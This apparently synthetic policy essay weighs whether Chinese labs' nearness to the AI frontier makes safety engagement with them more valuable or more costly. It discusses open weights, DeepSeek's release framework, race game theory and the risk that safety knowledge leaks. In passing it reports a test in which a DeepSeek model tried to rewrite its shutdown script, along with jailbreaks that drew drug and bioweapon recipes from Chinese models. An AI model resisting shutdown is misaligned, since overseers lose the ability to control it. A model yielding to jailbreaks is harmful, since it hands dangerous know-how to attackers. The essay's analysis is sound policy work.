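# Whether Chinese labs' closeness to the AI frontier raises the value of engaging them on safety

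## The labs, the question and what engagement means

Several Chinese companies release AI models that trail the best American ones by months. Engagement means any contact, from a conference to technical help, through which foreign governments, companies or researchers try to get the Chinese companies to act more safely. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the small gap between the models makes engagement more worthwhile, more dangerous, or neither.

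The frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. In practice, it usually means the most capable models the public can use, since developers keep some models to themselves. The capability gap is how far one group of models trails another, and analysts usually give it as the number of months since the leading group reached the trailing group's current level.

### Four developers

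According to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026), Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The Hangzhou company first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised roughly 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) presents that contribution as Liang's way of keeping control. After a second round that autumn, the vehicle that pools the new investors held 17.3% of the company. Those investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the telecoms operator China Mobile, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

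Qwen is a family of models made by a team inside Alibaba, a very large company whose many businesses include e-commerce and cloud computing. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in a range of sizes, and in early December 2026 it released the weights of one called Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and it has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its main product is the Kimi series, whose latest large model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

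Zhipu, also known as Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models. It began as a spin-out from Tsinghua University (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*) and is now publicly traded.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have released most of their main models with open weights, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs proprietary. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. An understanding with only the first four labs would therefore leave out several firms that could release equally capable models.

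### Open weights, safeguards and safety frameworks

A model's weights are the parameters, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone is free to download, use and modify. Releasing the weights doesn't make a model fully open source, because the developer usually keeps the training data and much of the code. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can switch the model off, but it can't recall or disable copies on other people's machines.

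Open weights also limit what safeguards can do. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse a harmful request or fail to carry it out. Some are trained into the weights, and a person who has the weights can train them out. Others are filters that run on the developer's servers and aren't included in the download. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 12% with the provider's filters running and 40% without them. The lower rate roughly applies to people who use DeepSeek's website, and the higher one to people who download the weights and don't build their own filters.

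A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026, and its treatment of open weights makes it a useful example. The company approves hosted service and open-weight release separately. Before releasing weights it tests the model without the server-side filters, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model of the day and with the leading closed ones:

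- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedure.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must carry out a further risk analysis, add mitigations and get the approval of its ethics committee.
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek can release the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) puts it.

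So DeepSeek's own policy makes closeness to the frontier the trigger for caution. It is unclear how much the policy will bind the company, since its own experts make the judgments and there are no fixed numerical limits. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cautions that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will strictly follow rules they wrote themselves, especially where safety and commercial interest conflict.

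### Why the question came up twice

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of benchmarks, but OpenAI had already announced a much stronger successor, o3, so DeepSeek had come close to the previous American model rather than the newest. The release was still a shock. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion.

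Eight days after R1's release, Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that as Chinese capabilities grow, so does the risk that a Chinese model becomes powerful enough to cause harm worldwide. He noted that an earlier and weaker DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. He proposed bringing more Chinese companies into the safety promises that Western developers had already made. The incident showed that a lab could produce a strong model without strong safeguards, though a drug recipe is far from global harm. R1 suggested that such labs would soon have much stronger models.

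The question came up again in July 2026, when the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios concluded in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, but one ranking in one kind of coding is weak support for such a broad claim.

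K3 also revived an argument about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer capability without access to the stronger model's weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can explain a model as good as K3. The dispute matters for engagement because a lab that depends heavily on distillation might fall back if American companies managed to block it, while a lab that can do without it will stay close whatever they do.

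### Five kinds of engagement

People who argue about "engaging China on AI safety" often have different activities in mind. It helps to separate five:

- Talks between experts. Leading scientists from China and the West have signed joint statements that call for guardrails on AI and for coordination between their countries. The signatories speak for themselves and bind no company.
- Talks between governments. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and they kept export controls on advanced chips off the agenda, as Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) noted.
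- Public commitments. Before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, the organisers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company promises known as the Seoul Commitments, asked Chinese companies to join. Of the Chinese developers, only Zhipu signed at the summit, though 17 Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge that December.
- Exchange of testing methods. Each side shows the other how it looks for dangerous capabilities, without having to hand over a model. A foreign testing institute and DeepSeek could, for example, compare how they test a model once they have removed its filters. Concordia AI's shutdown test doesn't belong here, because Concordia is itself Chinese and because testing a company's model is different from trading methods with the company.
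- Technical or commercial help offered as an inducement. Here the foreign side gives something the developer wants in return for safer conduct. Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi. China Money Network mentions no safety condition in those talks, so as reported they are ordinary business. They would become engagement if a cloud company agreed to host Kimi only after Moonshot had published the results of certain safety tests.

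The list runs roughly from activities in which the parties only talk to activities in which they exchange something of value. The boundaries are not sharp, since government talks can end in a public commitment and experts' meetings may lead to trading test methods. But the differences are large enough that a good argument against offering help in exchange for safety may not apply to a scientists' meeting.

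### Three questions inside one

Whether closeness raises the value of engagement depends on three things: how much harm a Chinese model could do, how likely engagement is to change a developer's conduct, and what engagement costs. In a very simple model,

$$V = (p_1 - p_0) \cdot H - C$$

where $V$ is the value of engaging, $H$ is the harm that safer conduct would prevent, $p_1$ is the chance of safer conduct with engagement, $p_0$ is the chance of it without, and $C$ is the cost.

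Closeness probably raises $H$. An open-weight model near the frontier may give an attacker a lot that is new, while a model weaker than those already free to download gives them little. Absolute capability matters too, because if the whole field advances quickly, a model a year behind can be more dangerous than the leading model of two years earlier. There is wide agreement that closeness raises $H$. Singer saw the risk growing with Chinese capabilities, and *Red Lines* calls advanced Chinese systems a serious and growing threat to American national security.

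Engagement can become more or less valuable as the gap closes, even if the harm $H$ grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $H$ is 100, engagement raises the chance of safer conduct by 10 percentage points, and its downsides amount to 4. Engagement is then worth 6. If the gap closes, $H$ might double to 200 and the downsides rise to 6. If engagement still adds 10 points, its value rises to 14. If it adds only 5 points, perhaps because a company within reach of the lead is less willing to slow down, its value falls to 4.

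The term $p_1 - p_0$ is easy to get wrong because a developer may become safer for reasons unrelated to foreign contact. DeepSeek's framework draws some of its red-line categories from a document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese. If DeepSeek would have written the same policy without foreign contact, the policy is not a benefit of engagement, however good it is.

This term probably also differs from lab to lab. Moonshot wants a stock-market listing and American cloud hosts, so outsiders have something to offer it. DeepSeek has plenty of money, and its founder, Liang, is firmly in control. He told investors that the company wanted only to make its models more intelligent, according to a source quoted by Jiang. It's harder to see what a foreign company could offer Liang, though an argument that certain tests lead to better models might interest him.

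What the engaging side gives up depends more on the kind of engagement than on the lab. A meeting of scientists takes little beyond time and travel, unless someone reveals more than they meant to. An inducement always requires giving something up, since it has to offer the developer something it wants. Exchanges of testing methods fall in between, depending on how much a test teaches about building the capability it measures.

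Three positions dominate the debate. The first is that engagement becomes more valuable as the gap between Chinese labs and the frontier shrinks. The second is that a smaller gap makes engagement more dangerous, because anything the Chinese side gains from it matters more in a close race. The third is that the size of the gap matters less than what the two sides exchange, and that some narrow exchanges are worth having however large the gap is.

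## The case that a small gap makes engagement more valuable

People who hold this view reach it by different routes. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, starts from the damage a Chinese model could do. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from the danger of losing a race. Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, is mostly concerned with whether Chinese companies and officials would respond. Their arguments fit together roughly like this:

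1. A lab near the frontier can cause harm far beyond China's borders.
2. The safety measures at American labs don't cover that lab's models.
3. Nobody can recall open weights after the lab has released them.
4. Neither country can win the race by a margin wide enough to make the other's labs irrelevant.
5. So it is worth paying something to change how the Chinese lab behaves.

None of them sets the argument out in this form, and each relies on some of the premises much more than on others.

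### Harm that crosses borders

The first premise is Singer's. In January 2025 his only evidence was a jailbroken chatbot, but he had better evidence the following year. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably have similar abilities soon. A bank that runs the flawed software faces the same attack whether the attacker uses an American or a Chinese model.

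If the American lead is at most a year and shrinking, a catastrophe caused by a Chinese model is nearly as worrying as one caused by an American model. A Chinese model will probably be able to do by next spring whatever the leading American model can do this spring.

The gap is also the time that defenders have to prepare. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a limited set of institutions, which set off a rush to patch vulnerable software. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months. If the gap is three months instead of twelve, defenders have a quarter of the time to fix the vulnerabilities that the leading model finds, and much more depends on whether the Chinese model refuses to help an attacker.

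The danger depends on what a model can do as well as on its rank, so the gap is mainly a measure of how soon after the American labs a Chinese lab will reach a dangerous level of capability.

### What American safeguards miss

The second premise is almost certainly true, since Anthropic can decide what Claude refuses to do but has no such control over Kimi. Singer applied the point to the Seoul Commitments, which he thought would be of limited use if companies from one of the two leading countries stayed out. Chinese models are also used outside China. Maxwell (2026) mentions in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi.

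The premise is weaker if "safety measures" includes defences that work against any model. A bank that has patched its software, for example, doesn't need a safety commitment from Moonshot. Singer himself lists tighter physical security at biological laboratories among the most useful protections. Spending on such defences is at least a partial alternative to engagement, so someone who thinks defenders can move quickly should value engagement less.

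### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a lab has openly released a model's weights, talking to the lab can't make the existing copies any safer, so engagement has to affect what the lab does before release, and perhaps before training.

What outsiders ask for also matters. Users can train safeguards out of an open model, as DeepSeek has acknowledged in *Nature*, so persuading a lab to add more refusals may achieve very little. Requests to leave hazardous material out of the training data and to hold back the weights of the most dangerous models look more promising. A paper from the UK AI Security Institute and guidance from a Chinese standards committee both recommend the first, according to Tse in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from September 2025.

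Tse also thinks openness should make trust between companies and governments easier. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, so foreigners don't have to rely on the developer's word. This probably helps, although testing a released model reveals nothing about the models a lab is still training in private.

### A race that neither side can safely run

Goldstein and Salib (2025) rely mainly on the fourth premise in their Lawfare essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They argue that the closer the contest for a powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes, and they reject the view that DeepSeek's success meant America should race harder.

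They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who has the full ten miles to go, should probably run. But if both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Say that winning is worth 100 to a country, losing costs it 300, and a truce is worth 20, because both sides still get the economic benefits of AI. If $p$ is the country's chance of winning, the expected value of racing is

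$$100p - 300(1-p) = 400p - 300$$

Racing beats the truce only if it is worth more than 20, which requires $p$ to be above 0.8. A country with a 95% chance of winning should race, since racing is worth 80 to it. At even odds, racing is worth −100, so the truce is far better. As the leader's advantage shrinks, its better option changes from racing to the truce.

The result depends heavily on how bad losing is. If losing is worth −50 instead of −300, racing at even odds is worth 25, slightly more than the truce. Goldstein and Salib, like the people who want to race harder, assume that the loser might face permanent domination. Someone who expects the loser to end up only poorer and weaker has much less reason to accept Goldstein and Salib's conclusion.

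Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that AI might be a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, perhaps because better AI speeds up the economic growth that pays for still better AI. In such a race, the leader should push harder the further ahead it is. They reply that two countries in a near tie gain the least from each extra investment, and that either can cancel the other's gains by spending as much, so momentum is a better reason to extend a big lead than to start racing from a near tie. This seems right for an exact tie, but if AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, a lead of several months might be enough for momentum to take hold.

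Their proposal is also far more ambitious than what Singer wants. They suggest a joint lab with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control for the two countries and an equal split of the tax revenue. They want the lab to stay at the frontier so that both countries get the most powerful systems at about the same time. They look to the inspections under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, as a model for checks on cheating.

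A reader can accept the fourth premise and reject all of this, because the argument for engagement requires only that Chinese labs keep producing models capable enough to be dangerous. But the premise doesn't settle when to engage. China Books Review also describes the American lead as probably temporary, yet warns against extending cooperation too early, because China's record of cyber-espionage is a high barrier to trust.

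### Mattering more and working better

If all four premises are true, a lot depends on how Chinese labs behave, but foreigners may still be unable to change that behaviour. In the earlier formula, the premises imply that the harm $H$ is large, but they don't establish the size of $p_1 - p_0$, the difference that engagement makes. The argument also needs the premise that people outside China can change a lab's conduct, and that the harm this prevents outweighs the downsides of engaging.

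In 2025, Singer supported this by pointing to a "surprising consensus". The AIIA Commitments, a pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024, resembled the Seoul Commitments so closely, with some identical wording, that he believed Seoul had directly inspired them. He also described how such a pledge could gain force. The alliance works under the guidance of a government ministry, and its working groups' recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary promise might therefore become regulation even if the companies don't keep it in the meantime.

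*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more direct route, in which Chinese regulators would also require tests for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. China already requires developers of public chatbots to assess their models before release, but most of the 31 risk categories in its April 2025 national standard concern content, discrimination and similar harms, not catastrophes.

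They think the idea fits China's existing system. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, the first two of which are prevention and monitoring. A safety framework serves much the same purpose through capability tests and planned responses, so Chinese officials could adopt one as an extension of their own emergency planning, without presenting it as a foreign import. And a government that can make companies meet 31 categories of content and security rules can surely make them test whether a model helps with bioweapons. If so, foreigners might get more from talking to regulators and the people who draft standards than to the labs.

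Tse's evidence is about political will. In his *Time* op-ed *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), he cites a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the Chinese market. In the podcast interview, he said that his support for international cooperation felt mainstream in China. Tse knows the Chinese system far better than most of his Western readers, but he also runs an organisation that exists partly to promote such cooperation. The product removals may also have little to do with catastrophic risk.

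Others are more doubtful. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), responding to Singer, supports dialogue but warns against letting the search for common ground hide how China sees AI and its strategic importance. In September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" earlier that month.

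A more awkward problem for the optimists is that if China takes safety seriously, its labs are more likely to respond to engagement but also more likely to become safer without it. Tse's evidence therefore raises $p_0$ as well as $p_1$. Engagement adds the most where a lab or regulator is willing to act but lacks something that foreigners have. Testing methods may be one example. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Singer's Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan observes that technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China. He wants the two countries to share approaches to testing for this reason. Tse thinks so few Chinese companies had published results on catastrophic risks by 2025 because complying with the required tests left them with little appetite for doing more.

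Singer's comparison of 2024 with 2026 offers some support for the idea that closeness itself makes engagement more likely to work. The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. By 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. A developer that watches its own model find serious software flaws may well need less persuading than one that only reads about the problem. But that would be an effect of more capable models, and it could occur with a gap of any size. The case that closeness makes engagement more likely to succeed is therefore much weaker than the strong case that it makes engagement matter more.

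### Why not restrict chips instead?

The same four premises could support a different policy. If Chinese labs are close behind, dangerous and prone to release models that nobody can recall, perhaps the United States should slow them down by denying them advanced chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew this conclusion from R1.

Singer and Sheehan would keep the chip controls and talk to China anyway. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and thinks a grand bargain over AI is neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a country that does it as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. He says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want a bargain over chips. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China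 cannot slow the AI race* (2026) likewise holds that America's security interest in the matter doesn't depend on trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own development.

Engagement can affect what a Chinese lab does with a dangerous capability, even if export controls delay when the lab reaches it. If controls delay a model by a year, its developer must still decide whether to test it before releasing the weights. Engagement would be pointless only if controls kept Chinese labs below the dangerous level indefinitely.

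Goldstein and Salib can't give that reply, because their joint lab would put the best systems in Chinese hands as well as American ones. They see more danger in one country pulling suddenly ahead, since the other might start a war before the advantage became overwhelming. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby objects to the controls because he considers the race tied and says that Chinese firms get around them by renting data-centre capacity abroad, according to *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his *New York Times* essay.

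Tse doesn't make lifting export controls a condition of cooperation, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that they had bred resentment in China and were perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to common ground. On this view, controls and cooperation are compatible in principle, but the controls make cooperation less likely to succeed. A commentator in Townhall (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from meetings with Chinese Communist Party advisers and heads of AI labs. The advisers and lab heads complained about export controls and related restrictions, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk, which the commentator took as proof that American pressure was working. The pressure may be working, but they may also have hoped that talks about risk would get the controls relaxed, and that kind of hope is what went wrong in Geneva.

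In practice, export controls and safety engagement have run side by side. Officials left chip controls out of their September 2026 dialogue. In October, Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco. Maxwell reports that American researchers there wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. The following month, the United States and nine allies signed a declaration meant to limit China's access to advanced AI technology. Keeping export controls rules out a joint lab or a deal that trades the controls away. It still allows expert meetings, public commitments and exchanges of testing methods, although the controls may make the Chinese side less forthcoming in all three.

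### What would count against the position

The argument would be seriously weakened if the gap widened to several years and stayed there. Chinese models would then give attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, and defenders would have plenty of time to prepare. Evidence that a lead of a few months was growing rapidly by itself would weaken the fourth premise in particular, since the leading country might then win by a wide margin after all.

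Changes in how Chinese labs release models would also affect the value of engagement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, and that Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. If the strongest Chinese models generally stayed on their makers' servers, people could still misuse them, but their makers could withdraw them. Outsiders would have less reason to hurry, and they could no longer test the weights themselves.

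This argument would be weakest if Chinese labs became safer at the same rate with or without foreign contact. Thorbecke thinks the pressure on them comes partly from debates abroad but increasingly from within China, where officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. If labs with almost no foreign contact adopted the same tests and release rules as labs with a lot of it, Chinese labs' conduct would matter just as much, but there would be little reason to spend resources on influencing it.

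When the podcast's host asked Tse how he could tell whether his dialogues worked, he suggested judging them by whether they take up urgent topics that nobody was discussing before and whether they produce joint statements. A dialogue could do well on both measures without changing anything at a lab. Better evidence would be that, because of the contact, a lab ran a dangerous-capability test or decided not to release a model's weights.

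## The case that a small gap makes engagement more costly

A person can agree that Chinese labs' conduct matters a great deal and still oppose engaging them, because engagement carries risks that a close race may increase. Critics describe four. Sharing safety knowledge can make Chinese models more capable. American labs can lose a lead that gives them time for their own safety work. Foreign partners can lend credibility to a government whose idea of safety includes censorship. And a country that does not intend to slow down can use talks to slow its rival. Few of these critics oppose every kind of contact, and some want more of it.

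### Safety knowledge that makes models better

During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, starts from this precedent and then explains why AI safety is harder to share. Permissive action links don't make a weapon more powerful, but many techniques that make AI models safer can also make them more useful.

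RAND describes three ways this can happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it works just as well when the raters reward Communist Party ideology as when they reward freedom and equality. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can be used to train a model to be better at them, since it already contains the tasks and usually a way to score the answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are no safer than the old ones, but they help developers who are short of chips, as many Chinese developers are under export controls.

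Sharing safety knowledge could also be risky even when it adds nothing to a model's abilities, because people may take more risks with a system they think is safer. One reason American officials did not give Pakistan permissive action links was the fear that it would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness once it had better control over them. Similarly, a Chinese military that trusted its AI slightly more might deploy a system that was still unreliable where an error could start a crisis. This is possible, but it is not a sufficient argument against engagement on its own, because it applies equally to the safety work that Chinese researchers do by themselves, which hardly anyone wants them to stop.

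RAND grants some truth to the objection that leakage matters little because China's researchers are very good and will discover most of the same things anyway. But it answers that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster. That condition looks closer to being met than it did in January 2025. Amodei (2026) wrote in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

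Suppose an exchange saves a Chinese lab two months of work. That would erase a twelfth of a 24-month American lead, or half of a four-month lead. The same leak therefore does more damage when the gap is small, which is the core of the critics' case. But a lab only four months behind already knows most of what the leader knows, so a safety exchange is less likely to save it two months. Leakage is probably most damaging where the overall gap is small but the American side is far ahead in the particular skill under discussion.

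The argument applies to exchanges of testing methods and to technical help offered as an inducement. It also applies to some proposals for government talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends sharing AI research as part of the official dialogue, and how far the argument applies there depends largely on which research is shared. The argument largely doesn't apply to public commitments or to most meetings of scientists, unless the scientists discuss unpublished technical detail.

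RAND makes roughly the same distinction. It considers non-technical subjects safer, such as frameworks for managing risk, definitions of the "red lines" at which a model becomes more worrying, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. Some of these could still have the brakes effect, but they are much less likely to reveal sensitive technical insights. The United States might even learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to set it up.

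RAND also gives a reason to start early. American experts had a history of contact with their Soviet counterparts before the two countries shared nuclear safety technology, and the lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even when circumstances favoured it. Anyone who takes the commentary's warning about technical leakage seriously should therefore do the same with its advice to build relationships now.

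The best defense of the more technical exchanges is that a safety meeting is a poor way to acquire capability. A lab can read published research, hire people or train on the outputs of American models. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of training on such outputs. A leak from an exchange can still do harm, but only to the extent that the lab learns something sooner than it would have elsewhere.

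### A lead as time for safety work

Dario Amodei is the best-known defender of an American lead, but his argument for it has changed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek released R1, he argued almost entirely from the balance of power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

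R1 didn't change his mind about export controls, because he thought their purpose was to keep China from getting millions of chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He called DeepSeek's staff smart, curious researchers who had to answer to an authoritarian government, and he didn't regard them as adversaries. The essay doesn't mention safety talks, so it supports the critics of engagement only indirectly, by giving them a reason to place more value on every month of the lead.

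Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety as well as for power. In a tight race, he argued, each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would reach superintelligence first. A developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop and investigate a worrying test result, as it could with a comfortable lead.

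Amodei's September 2026 essay implies that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that alignment, getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, has time to catch up. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But he also believes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", as does the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amodei gives two reasons in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length. Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and even if those projects avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

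This is consistent, but the numbers are awkward. If the safety work takes $T$ months and the lead is $L$ months, American labs can cover at most $L$ of those months on their own. The remaining

$$T - L$$

months have to come from an agreement under which Chinese labs slow down too. Say that $T$ is 18, in the middle of Amodei's range. With a lead of six months, two-thirds of the time has to come from coordination. With a lead of 18 months, none of it does. The smaller the lead, the more an American slowdown depends on China, so an argument that began as a reason to guard the lead becomes a reason to negotiate.

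Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes this point much more strongly. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, think that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If the deal failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, they would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. So Lifland doesn't think the lead is worthless either, only far too short to get the risk very low by itself.

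Amodei's position is closer to this than his warning about a Chinese lead might suggest. The third step of his September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent possible. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated this step as safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and applauded the White House for agreeing with Beijing on an incident hotline.

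Anthropic makes the most direct claim that closeness hurts engagement in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The paper holds that the prospects for productive engagement are best when the United States has a large lead in capability. It argues that such a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing, whereas a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic thought that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That matches the extra year or two that Amodei, its chief executive, wants for safety work, so if the plan succeeded, American labs might be able to slow down for that long without falling behind.

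The claim about leverage may be right, but a wide gap also gives defenders more time, so engagement would work best when it is least needed. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. A very large lead also has its own dangers. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to reach a decisive advantage.

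The argument rules out only engagement that would shrink the American lead. Trading chips or access to the best American models for safer conduct would do that, as would Goldstein and Salib's joint lab and any treaty that slowed American labs by more than their lead while Chinese labs carried on. Meetings between scientists or a hotline would not, which is presumably why Anthropic can support dialogue with Chinese experts in the same paper. A Chinese company that keeps a promise to test its models before release may even lengthen the American lead slightly, since testing takes time.

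### Credit for a different idea of safety

In late 2025 *Nature* published an opinion article arguing that China was leading the world in AI governance and that other countries had to engage with it. The article urged governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed in July. Alex Colville replied for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. He worried that foreign scientists, dismayed by Washington's retreat from AI governance, would give Beijing undeserved credit for safety.

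Part of the problem is that the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it includes the security of the political system. Colville's group had repeatedly found that Chinese models promote the Communist Party's political goals, for instance by suppressing sensitive speech. A foreign institute that praises China's "AI safety" rules without qualification therefore praises rules on political content along with those that might prevent a catastrophe.

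But Colville puts more weight on Beijing's motives and on weak safeguards. China's 2017 plan for AI named a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. When the country's internet regulator later published a safety framework full of phrases familiar from the international debate, an official commentary said it would help win foreign trust and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Meanwhile, despite China's many AI rules, Colville's group used a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax.

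He doesn't discuss the size of the gap, but it bears on his argument. A foreign endorsement does little for a lab with a poor model, because few people outside China want the model. For a lab near the frontier, the endorsement might persuade a foreign bank or ministry to adopt its product.

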